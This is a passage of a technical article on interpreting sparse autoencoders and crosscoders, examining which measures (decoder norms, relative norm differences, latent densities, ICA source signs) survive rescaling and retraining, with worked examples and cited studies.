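Rescaling latents doesn't change their contribution norms, but changing the space that contains their decoder vectors can. Suppose latents A and B have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of length 1, and contribution norms of 4 and 6. If the change of space, D, adds the second entry of each vector to the first, A's vector stays the same but B's becomes (1, 1). The angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees, and B's contribution norm rises to about 8.5. If D instead triples the first entry, A's contribution norm rises to 12, which is larger than B's.

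Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, applied such a matrix to its hidden vectors, and adjusted the final classifier to match. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. On average, 0.72 of the neighbours on either list were on both, which corresponds to about eight shared neighbours out of ten. In a network for classifying small photographs, the cosines changed by only 0.05 on average, but the overlap was again 0.72.

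These experiments put D directly before a linear classifier, where nothing restricts D. If the hidden vectors come out of a ReLU, multiplying them by D can give vectors that no ReLU layer could produce. The altered network makes the same predictions but may no longer satisfy the original model's assumptions, which is the distinction economists draw between observational and modeling equivalence.

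### Choosing another measure of length

If ordinary length is a convention, another convention might be better. Cain discusses whitening, which chooses D so that the transformed data vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated. D can still include any rotation, but rotations don't change lengths or angles, so cosines after whitening are well defined. They depend on the data set, just as activations scaled to unit variance do.

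Another option is to choose the inner product (the rule for computing dot products) so that unrelated concepts are at right angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses a "causal inner product" of this kind, for concepts that can vary independently of each other. Later work weakened the early experimental evidence that such concepts are at right angles under it, by pointing out that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions.

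*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines an inner product under which different feature directions are at right angles. These right angles can't be evidence that the features are unrelated, because the definition guarantees them. If a dictionary has more vectors than dimensions, no inner product can put all its vectors at right angles to each other, because an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions.

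Some quantities need no inner product at all. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a probe, which reads a number from the internal vector, transforms differently from a steering vector, which someone adds to it. In an SAE, the encoder row w behaves like a probe and the decoder vector d like a steering vector. When D turns d into Dd, it must turn w into wD⁻¹ for the activation to stay the same. The cosine between w and d can then change, but the plain product w·d cannot:

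(wD⁻¹)(Dd) = wd.

This product measures how much the number entering a latent's ReLU rises when we add the latent's own decoder vector to the input. Rescaling the latent doesn't change the product either, because rescaling multiplies w by c and divides d by c. The product is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for A and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for B.

### What normalization layers allow

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, restrict D much more than Cain's linear classifier does. Their layers read from and add to an internal vector, the residual stream. A normalization step adjusts the vector's size before a layer reads it. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a trained number, its gain. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries.

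Most choices of D interfere with this step. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so RMSNorm divides them by the same number. If we triple the first entries, the vectors become (9, 4) and (15, 0), with lengths of about 9.8 and 15, so RMSNorm divides them by different numbers. No fixed change to the later weights can correct this, because the correction would have to differ between inputs.

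*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which rotations and reflections remain possible when the per-entry gains stay separate parameters.

| Normalization | Allowed changes to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Reorder the entries, and optionally flip all their signs together |
| RMSNorm | Reorder the entries, and flip the sign of any of them |

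LayerNorm doesn't allow separate sign flips because they would change the average it subtracts. For RMSNorm, the theorem requires that no two entries have equal gains in every normalization layer. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair. If one moves the gains into the next layer's weights, an RMSNorm model allows any rotation.

All these changes preserve lengths and angles. Sweeney also shows that if we transform an SAE's encoder and decoder to match, its activations and reconstruction error stay the same. These changes therefore don't affect contribution norms in the residual stream or cosines between decoder vectors. We can also multiply the entire residual stream by a constant, a change that Sweeney's theorem leaves aside and that normalization cancels almost exactly. This only changes the units, so it doesn't affect angles or ratios of lengths.

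Sweeney applied random allowed changes to seven models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and their outputs changed by at most about 0.0001. Flipping the signs of individual entries in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the outputs by more than 100.

Ordinary length has a special role in a transformer because normalization depends on it. But it doesn't measure influence, because the gains and later weights amplify some directions more than others.

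The sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries could replace ordinary length in a norm rule, but it is less robust. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs preserves the sum, while most rotations change it, so it is invariant only while the gains stay separate.

### One latent with two decoder vectors

The best-documented misreading of decoder vectors involves their lengths. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary shared by two models, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced partly to find out what changes when a developer trains a model further. Each latent has one activation on each input but two decoder vectors, one for each model. For a base model and the chat model made from it, the two reconstructions are

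h_base ≈ f₁d₁ᵇᵃˢᵉ + f₂d₂ᵇᵃˢᵉ + …

h_chat ≈ f₁d₁ᶜʰᵃᵗ + f₂d₂ᶜʰᵃᵗ + …

A concept that exists only in the chat model should have a base vector of length zero, because the base reconstruction has no use for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of each latent's two vectors. In one common version, the relative norm difference is

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖ − ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖) / max(‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖, ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖)).

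It is 0 if only the base vector has any length, 0.5 if both vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the chat vector has any length.

Rescaling the latent doesn't change Δ. If we multiply the activation by c, we have to divide both decoder vectors by c, and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of Δ. For example, lengths of 1 and 0.5 give a Δ of 0.75, and so do lengths of 10 and 5. We can't normalise the two vectors separately, since a single activation can't compensate for two different factors. Requiring both vectors to have length 1 would be a substantive restriction that makes every Δ equal to 0.5.

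Δ depends on the units of the two models. Doubling all the chat model's internal vectors would move Δ from 0.5 to 0.75 for a latent whose two decoder vectors were equally long. This happens to some extent in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model has larger internal vectors than the base model. The larger vectors move the whole distribution of Δ towards the chat side.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on these two Gemma models. Most latents fell into three groups, one near each end of the scale and one in the middle. A natural reading was that the end groups were concepts specific to the base model or the chat model, and the middle group was concepts shared by both.

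### How an L1 penalty creates exclusive latents

The usual penalty for these crosscoders is

f (‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖),

summed over latents. Rescaling doesn't change it, but adding the two lengths has an effect of its own. An update from Anthropic in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that it encourages latents with a substantial vector for only one model, whereas computing a single length over both vectors together does not.

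A small calculation shows why. Suppose that on some input a concept should contribute 1 to the chat model and 0.5 to the base model. Write a and b for the contributions that the crosscoder gives it. With a penalty weight of 1, the cost is

(1 − a)² + (0.5 − b)² + a + b.

The penalty lowers each contribution by 0.5, so the best values are a = 0.5 and b = 0. The base vector becomes zero and Δ is 1, although the true contributions give 0.75. If the penalty uses √(a² + b²), the length of the two contributions taken together, instead of a + b, both shrink by the same proportion. The best values are then about a = 0.55 and b = 0.28, and Δ stays at 0.75.

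*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem Complete Shrinkage. The concept is present in the base model, but the penalty pushes its base vector to zero, so the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

They also describe a second problem, Latent Decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. If a concept contributes 3 to each model, a shared latent adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together also add 3 + 3 = 6 and give the same reconstructions. The L1 penalty is therefore the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones.

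Decoupling can reduce the number of latents a dictionary uses. If a concept sometimes occurs in both models, sometimes only in the chat model and sometimes only in the base model, an accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. But two exclusive latents achieve the same loss. The chat-only latent is then specific to the chat model on only some of the inputs where it fires.

### Testing whether a latent is specific to one model

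To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues ask how well a latent's chat contribution explains the internal vectors of the base model. They look for the factor β that minimises the sum over inputs of

‖β f dᶜʰᵃᵗ − y‖²,

where y is the vector to be explained. The solution is

β = Σ f (dᶜʰᵃᵗ·y) / (‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖² Σ f²).

Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's β gives a ratio for each latent. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models contain the concept equally. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio, because f and dᶜʰᵃᵗ enter the problem only as a product.

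A high ratio indicates Complete Shrinkage if y is the reconstruction error, calculated without the latent's own contribution, and Latent Decoupling if y is the reconstruction. In the example with true contributions of 1 and 0.5, the latent contributes 0.5 to the chat model. If the concept has the same direction in both models, β is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the base model's error and 1/0.5 = 2 for the chat model's. The ratio is 0.5, which correctly shows that the concept is half as strong in the base model, even though Δ is 1.

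The assumption about direction is plausible for a base model and its own chat version, but two separately trained models have no common set of axes, so one would first have to translate between them.

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the Gemma 2 2B models. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch, ranked here by f (‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖). Both had about 100 active latents per input.

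| Latents in each group | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only (Δ up to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (Δ from 0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only (Δ of at least 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

L1 training produced over twenty times as many chat-only latents as BatchTopK, but about two thirds of them failed the test. BatchTopK found more latents that are clearly specific to the chat model, with 301 having both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. The 301 outnumber the 134 in the table because they include latents with a Δ below 0.9.

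The L1 crosscoder also showed direct signs of decoupling. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which the chat vector of a chat-only latent and the base vector of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept. Others often fired together, as expected if training had split a shared concept in two.

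### An invariant that reflects the training objective

Minder and colleagues next tested whether latents with high Δ matter for the chat model's behaviour. From each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ, added their chat contributions to the base model's internal vector, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the unaltered chat model.

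With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with higher Δ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half with higher Δ did no better than the other half and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 latents by the β ratios instead identified the important ones almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

The two crosscoders captured the difference between the models about equally well but divided it among their latents differently. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the early gap in both cases, and 59% of the gap over full responses.

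Δ therefore passes the re-expression test but fails the refitting test. Rescaling the trained L1 crosscoder never changes the number of chat-only latents, but training with another objective reduces it from 3,176 to 134. The two runs also started with decoder vectors of different lengths, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the objective caused the drop. The calculations above fill that gap by showing that the L1 penalty changes which solutions are best. A Δ of 1 in the L1 crosscoder correctly measures its decoder vectors, but it is poor evidence that a concept is missing from the base model.

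The same pattern appeared in other models. Across five pairs, including versions of Llama and models trained further on medicine or reasoning, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the latents that the L1 crosscoder assigned only to the further-trained model failed the test. For BatchTopK, the range was 0% to 13.4%. But in the medical and reasoning pairs, the BatchTopK crosscoder had no latents with a Δ of at least 0.9, so its 0% there reflects only that there were no latents to test.

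### Crosscoders in 2026

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models, while an exclusive latent lowers it by 1 in a single model. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, so exclusive concepts can be left out. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling.

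*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some latents for each model in advance and fixes their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. The relative norms of these latents are therefore set by design and can't serve as evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also gave more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a real difference in a safety audit is worse than checking a false one.

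Exclusivity in real models can be tested without the crosscoder's norms by training a linear map from one model's internal vectors to the other's, translating each decoder vector with it, and steering both models. A feature counts as more exclusive if the two models respond differently. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, the reserved latents scored higher on this test than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents. A low score is evidence that the models share the feature, but a high score could also mean that the linear map translated the vector badly.

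They measure relative norm by dividing one length by the sum of both, so their numbers aren't interchangeable with Δ. A latent whose vectors have lengths 1 and 0.5 scores 0.75 on Δ and 0.67 on their measure. At a cutoff of 0.9, the shorter vector can be up to 20% as long as the other under Δ, but only up to 11% under their measure.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) calls comparing norms noisy and notes that many reserved latents represent shared concepts. It instead trains small additions to each layer of the base model to capture what further training changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) still compares norms, using Δ to contrast a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts on each input.

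Very specific training is a harder case, because it changes the internal vectors only slightly and a crosscoder gains little by representing the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss for predicting the difference between the two models' internal vectors, and allows only unshared latents to predict it. The method was tested on ten models trained to have a particular false belief, preference or harmful tendency. For all ten, steering with at least one of the three latents with the most extreme relative norms affected the trained behaviour. With standard BatchTopK crosscoders, this was true for at most half of the models.

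To check whether their method finds differences where none exist, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model. All relative norms of the unshared latents were between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This control is useful, but it doesn't test whether the method labels a shared concept as exclusive when the two models differ.

Even a latent that passes such checks may represent something already present in the base model. When Kassem and colleagues steered base models along the directions they had found, those models also showed harmful behaviour that they did not normally show. The further training had apparently activated an existing direction. Activating an existing direction and creating a new concept can both give a latent a long decoder vector for one model and a short one for the other, so the lengths can't show which happened.

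## Are rankings of features by density artifacts?

A latent's density is the share of inputs on which it is active. In the example with two latents, A fires on two of the ten inputs and B on five, so their densities are 0.2 and 0.5. Researchers plot densities to see how an SAE uses its latents, and they tend to distrust latents with very low or very high densities. A ranking by density can be mistaken for a list of the concepts that a language model uses most.

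If "active" means "above zero", rescaling can't change a density. It multiplies all of a latent's activations by the same positive number c, and

c fᵢ > 0 exactly when fᵢ > 0,

so the latent is active on the same inputs as before. Reordering the latents moves each density along with its latent. A ranking by density therefore passes the re-expression test. (Rescaling a latent before TopK compares raw activations can change the reconstructions, so it isn't a re-expression.) *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts activity at zero in this way.

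### Cut-offs above zero

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that weak activations often make little sense to a human reader. One may therefore want to count only the stronger ones, for example by calling a latent active when its activation exceeds 3.5.

| Scale | A when active | B when active | Density of A | Density of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
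| Decoder vectors of length 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Activations of variance 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A ranks first as fitted, B ranks first at unit length, and at unit variance neither latent ever counts as active.

Some published definitions allow this problem. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which applies SAEs to a network that detects faked images, defines activation frequency as the share of images on which a latent is "significantly non-zero". Comparing two latents on this measure requires a numerical threshold for "significantly" and a common scale. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a related measure, dominance, as a latent's share of the total activation on an input, which also depends on scale. On input 2, A's dominance is 73% (8/11) as fitted but 40% at unit length.

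We can fix this by scaling the cut-off with the latent, so that multiplying the activations by c also multiplies the cut-off by c. One way is to apply the cut-off to the contribution norm. A cut-off of 3.5 then corresponds to a raw activation of 7 for A and 1.75 for B, and the densities are 0.2 and 0.5 at every scale. Another way is to count activations above half of the latent's maximum, which gives the same two densities here.

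The two repairs can give different densities. A cut-off of 5 on the contribution norm gives A a density of 0, while a cut-off at half A's maximum activation still gives 0.2. The second rule also depends on outliers, as scaling to unit maximum does. If A fires at 16 on an eleventh input, its usual activations of 8 no longer exceed half the maximum, and its density falls to 1/11 even though it fires on more inputs than before.

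### An L1 penalty sets its own cut-off

Training can introduce a cut-off that no rescaling of the finished dictionary removes. The earlier one-latent calculation used a target contribution of length 2. For a target of length t, an L1 penalty of weight λ and a decoder vector held at length c, the best contribution norm is

t − λ/(2c),

or zero if this is negative. The latent fires only where t exceeds λ/(2c).

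Two new latents, P and Q, have perpendicular decoder vectors. On ten inputs, P should contribute 3 once and 0.4 four times, and Q should contribute 2 twice. The penalty weight is 1.

| Decoder length during training | Smallest t that makes a latent fire | Density of P | Density of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | just over 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Once a dictionary is trained, scaling its vectors to length 1 or to length 2 is an equally good choice of gauge. But training with length 2 instead of length 1, at the same penalty weight, reverses the ranking of features by density. Keeping length 1 and halving the penalty weight also reverses it, so density fails the refitting test.

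An early table in Anthropic's April 2024 update roughly shows the size of the effect for SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained with the norm-weighted penalty on the hidden layer of a one-layer language model. The latents' densities add up to the average number of active latents per input, so dividing that number by 131,072 gives the average density.

| Penalty weight | Active latents per input | Average density |
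|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.076% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.030% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.015% |

An average can fall without any latent changing rank, so this table alone doesn't show that the ranking changed. But the ranking would stay the same only if the penalty reduced the firing of common and rare latents to a similar degree, and P and Q show why we can't expect that.

The loss only loosely constrains density. In the same update, the researchers mention cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%. The average density must then have risen by 40%, because the number of active latents fell by only 30% while the total number of latents fell by 50%.

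Penalties that count active latents directly don't determine the ranking either. Smith and colleagues point out that an L0 penalty depends only on the average density, so two latents with densities of 0.2 and 0.5 incur the same penalty as two with densities of 0.35. TopK fixes the total number of active latents at k, but it also doesn't determine how often each latent is active.

Changing k can have a very uneven effect on density. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on a small language model and counted the latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. These made up 97.3% of the dictionary at k = 64, 89.4% at k = 128 and only 21.4% at k = 256. So when k rose fourfold, from 64 to 256, the average density of the latents in use rose eighteenfold, from about 0.8% to about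 15%. However, k = 256 is an extreme setting, since the model's internal vectors have only 512 entries.

### Other architectures and wider dictionaries

The shape of the penalty, as well as its weight, affects how often latents fire. In February 2024, Anthropic reported that an early version of its tanh penalty improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy but produced many more high-frequency latents than L1, some of them active on over 10% of inputs. The resulting dictionaries were much harder to interpret, and adjusting the penalty didn't help.

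Smith and colleagues took the opposite approach and added a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a Gemma 2 model, this largely removed latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens and slightly reduced accuracy. They warn that training may simply have split each such latent into several rarer ones. This is plausible because replacing one latent of density 0.2 with two of density 0.1 halves the sum of squared densities, from 0.04 to 0.02, even if the two together are no easier to interpret.

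*Position* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) plots density against rank for four SAE architectures on Pythia-160M. All four curves look roughly like power laws, but their slopes differ, and TopK and Gated SAEs have fewer latents that almost never fire than L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains one SAE to work at every k up to 128, and its densities are lower than those of an SAE trained only for k = 128. Being the hundredth densest latent therefore means something different in each of these dictionaries.

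An SAE's width affects which latents there are to rank. A small SAE may have one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text), while a larger one has separate latents for base64 letters and base64 digits. Each of these fires less often than the single latent, even though the text contains the same amount of base64.

Splitting can also be uneven. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* uses "dog" and "labrador" to explain why an optimal dictionary avoids a latent that fires only when another one does. One way to avoid this is absorption, in which the labrador latent fires on labradors and the dog latent fires only on other dogs. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of inputs and labradors in 6%. The dog latent then has a density of 4% and the labrador latent 6%, so the ranking puts labradors above dogs, although every labrador is a dog.

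### Which end of the ranking recurs

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed may not have the same latents to rank. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

Latents that fire more often recur more reliably across training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their match in another run, while the average was 0.96 for latents that fired more than about 26,700 times per million. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 seeds and found an average density of 0.44% for latents that reappear in nearly every run and 0.18% for those that reappear in almost none.

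Density is still a poor guide to whether a particular latent will recur. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, a classifier using only density could tell a stable latent from an unstable one 61% of the time when given one of each, compared with 50% for guessing. They excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times, which may explain part of the difference from the other results, since the rarest latents are the least reproducible.

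When a latent does recur, its density usually seems to be similar. Song and colleagues report this tendency in matched latents, though for L1 SAEs it holds only "often, but not always". Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents at k = 64 and k = 128.

There is good evidence that the high density of the top-ranked latents comes from the language model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took the latents active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the subspace spanned by their vectors from the model's internal vectors, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in other directions. Hardly any did, at either of two dictionary sizes. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of rarer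 latents, many dense latents remained. Some dense latents track information relevant to every token, such as its position in the sentence.

This doesn't make the individual densities properties of the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that changing the random seed largely preserves the dense subspace but changes the latents within it. Many of these latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and a dictionary with signed activations could replace each pair with a single, denser latent. The paper's results are compatible with the success of Smith and colleagues' penalty, since an SAE can use several rarer latents to describe a dense signal in the model.

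### The ultralow-density cluster

At the low-density end, an apparently distinct kind of feature turned out to be a by-product of training. When Bricken and colleagues trained very wide SAEs in 2023, the histogram of densities had a separate peak at extremely low values. Most latents were in this "ultralow density cluster", where they fired very rarely and had no obvious interpretation.

Neel Nanda replicated the result and found that the encoder rows of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, even across random seeds. The latents' decoder vectors looked random. Nanda could find no meaning for the shared encoder direction, though its recurrence across seeds might suggest that it reflects something about the language model.

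Anthropic's February 2024 update reported that the latents in the cluster put nearly all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active throughout the data. It suggests that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so training pushed their activations down whenever they fired, which shrank their weights on most neurons. The weakly active neurons were an exception because these SAEs subtracted a constant vector from the data before encoding, which gave those neurons a steady nonzero input. Weights with the opposite sign to this input acted like a negative bias and helped keep the latents off. On this explanation, the latents all ended up pointing the same way because they all received the same steady input.

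On this account, the cluster is "just a problem of the L1 regularization penalty" turning latents off before they become useful. Changing only the seed doesn't rule out an artifact, because all the runs had the same penalty and the same subtraction and could all reproduce it.

### How long a dead latent has been silent

Researchers can check only a finite sample of text before they call a latent dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million, and 65% in the one with 34 million.

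If a latent has density p and its firings are independent, the chance that it stays silent for n tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A latent that fires on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of ten million tokens, and so being counted as dead. In a sample ten times as large, the chance is about 0.005%. These figures assume that firings are independent, but real firings cluster in particular texts, which makes it more likely that a sample contains none. Some of the latents counted as dead in a very wide SAE may therefore respond to something rare.

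Other definitions use much shorter periods. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* marks a latent as dead during training if it goes 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens, without firing. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 19% chance of not firing in that period, but almost no chance of not firing for ten million tokens. This definition also affects the dictionary, because an extra loss term trains the latents marked dead to reconstruct what the others miss.

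Sampling error makes the ranking unreliable even among latents that fire too often to count as dead. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, fewer than 300 of 34 million latents are active on an average token, so the average latent fires fewer than 90 times in ten million tokens. A count of about 25 typically varies by 5 from sample to sample, so if two latents have counts of 25 and 30, we can't tell which is really more common.

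A feature's density also depends on the choice of text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes a GPT-2 dictionary, trained on mostly English web pages, in which a sparse latent for French loan words fires widely on French Wikipedia.

### From density to the frequency of a concept

A latent can miss its concept or fire without it. Its recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires, and its precision is the share of its firings on which the concept is present. The inputs with both the concept and a firing make up a share of all inputs equal to the concept's frequency times recall, and also to density times precision. So

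density = frequency of the concept × recall / precision.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured recall and precision on artificial data with 16,384 known features. SAEs with more active latents per input had higher recall and lower precision, both of which raise a latent's density relative to its feature's true frequency. The best architecture reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and precision) of about 0.88. A latent with that score might have a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.80, and fire 22% more often than the feature occurs. If its recall were 0.80 and its precision 0.98, it would fire 18% less often. Supervised classifiers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the data contained enough information to do better.

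The number of active latents can also change which concept a latent represents. In a small simulation in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the true features had firing rates from 5% to 34.5%, and an average of 11 were active per input. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were affected most. The density of a mixed latent therefore doesn't measure how often any one concept occurs.

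Rare concepts may be missing altogether. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave SAEs 3,200 latents, one for each true feature, and the correct average number of active latents. When the features differed in frequency, every architecture recovered only the most frequent. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with too few latents for all the features, the number of latents for a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another would get about 2.6 times as many.

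Within one dictionary and one data set, a density ranking is useful because it shows which latents someone reading the SAE's output will see most often. Smith and colleagues use density this way when they weight each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires. If latent A scored 0.9 and latent B scored 0.3, the plain average would be 0.6, but the weighted average would be 0.47 because B fires more often.

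Estimating how common a concept is requires labels from outside the dictionary. Suppose a latent has a density of 2%, and people checking a sample of texts find that it has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.3. The concept's frequency is then 2% × 0.6 / 0.3, or 4%. To measure recall, they must also check texts where the latent did not fire, because some of those may contain the concept.

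## Does the sign of a feature mean anything?

A ReLU latent is never negative, so its density is just the fraction of inputs on which it is positive. ICA sources can also be negative, but the data don't determine a source's sign, because flipping the signs of both the source and its mixing column leaves the data unchanged.

Take a source that equals 3 on 10% of inputs and −1/3 on the other 90%, so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose it affects two measurements through the mixing column (0.5, −2). On the rare inputs it contributes

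3 × (0.5, −2) = (1.5, −6).

After a flip, the source is −3 on those inputs and its column is (−0.5, 2), which again gives (1.5, −6).

### Two ways to choose a sign

One common rule makes the skewness of every source positive. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a source with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of the cubed values, here

0.1 × 27 − 0.9 × 1/27 ≈ 2.67.

Flipping the source would make this −2.67, so the rule keeps the original sign. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) uses the rule on GloVe word vectors, which describe each of 400,000 words by 300 numbers. ICA turns these into 300 sources, and Yamagiwa and colleagues read the meaning of each source from the words with the highest values. One source has "film", "films", "movie", "starring" and "directed" at the top, and the opposite sign would put these words at the bottom.

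Another rule makes the entry with the largest absolute value in each mixing column positive. In the example, that entry is −2, so the rule flips the sign of the source.

| Rule | Mixing column | Source on the rare inputs | What "positive pole" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive skewness | (0.5, −2) | 3 | The side with the rare, large values |
| Largest entry positive | (−0.5, 2) | −3 | The side on which the second measurement is high |

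The two rules put the positive pole at opposite ends of the same source. Either label is correct if its rule is stated, but "positive pole" has no meaning without one. Each rule picks exactly one sign except in a tie, such as when the source is symmetric and its skewness is 0. Near a tie, a small change in the data can reverse the choice.

Every source has mean 0, so under either rule a negative value only means "below average", not the opposite of what a positive value means. The source in the example is −1/3 on most inputs because whatever makes it large is absent there. For a source like the one about films, most words with slightly negative values probably have nothing to do with films, so looking for an "anti-film" meaning in them would be a mistake.

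Relative signs are more informative. A flip turns the entries 0.5 and −2 into −0.5 and 2, which still have opposite signs because (−a)(−b) = ab. So this source moves the two measurements in opposite directions whichever sign we choose. A flip also preserves whether two inputs lie on the same side of the source, so both facts are invariants. But we can't compare the signs of two different sources, since we can flip one without the other.

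A relative sign still depends on how we record the measurements. If we record debt instead of savings, a source that raises both income and savings will have opposite signs for income and debt. In a language model with RMSNorm, Sweeney's theorem lets us flip the signs of individual entries of the residual stream, so opposite signs in two entries of a decoder vector mean little. But a latent that makes "he" more likely and "she" less likely does so regardless of these flips.

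### A scale rule that also fixed a sign

A rule about scale can fix a sign without anyone noticing. This happened in economics with a model that closely resembles ICA. The model describes unexpected movements in a few economic series as a mixing matrix times a vector of unobserved shocks, one of which represents monetary policy. Because the shocks are Gaussian, the data don't determine the mixing matrix even up to scale, sign and order. Economists therefore draw many mixing matrices that fit equally well and report the spread of the results.

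In 2018, Baumeister and Hamilton used such a model with inflation, the federal funds rate (the interest rate that the US central bank steers) and the output gap (how far production is above or below its sustainable level). They scaled the monetary shock so that it raised the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Output then seemed more likely to rise than to fall, although higher interest rates should slow the economy. This worried them because they had imposed no sign restrictions and kept every draw. They blamed a hidden assumption in the standard way of drawing the matrices.

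*Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* (Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner, 2026) traces the result to the scaling. Six invented draws show how the scaling produces it.

| Interest rate | Output gap | Output gap after scaling the rate to +0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

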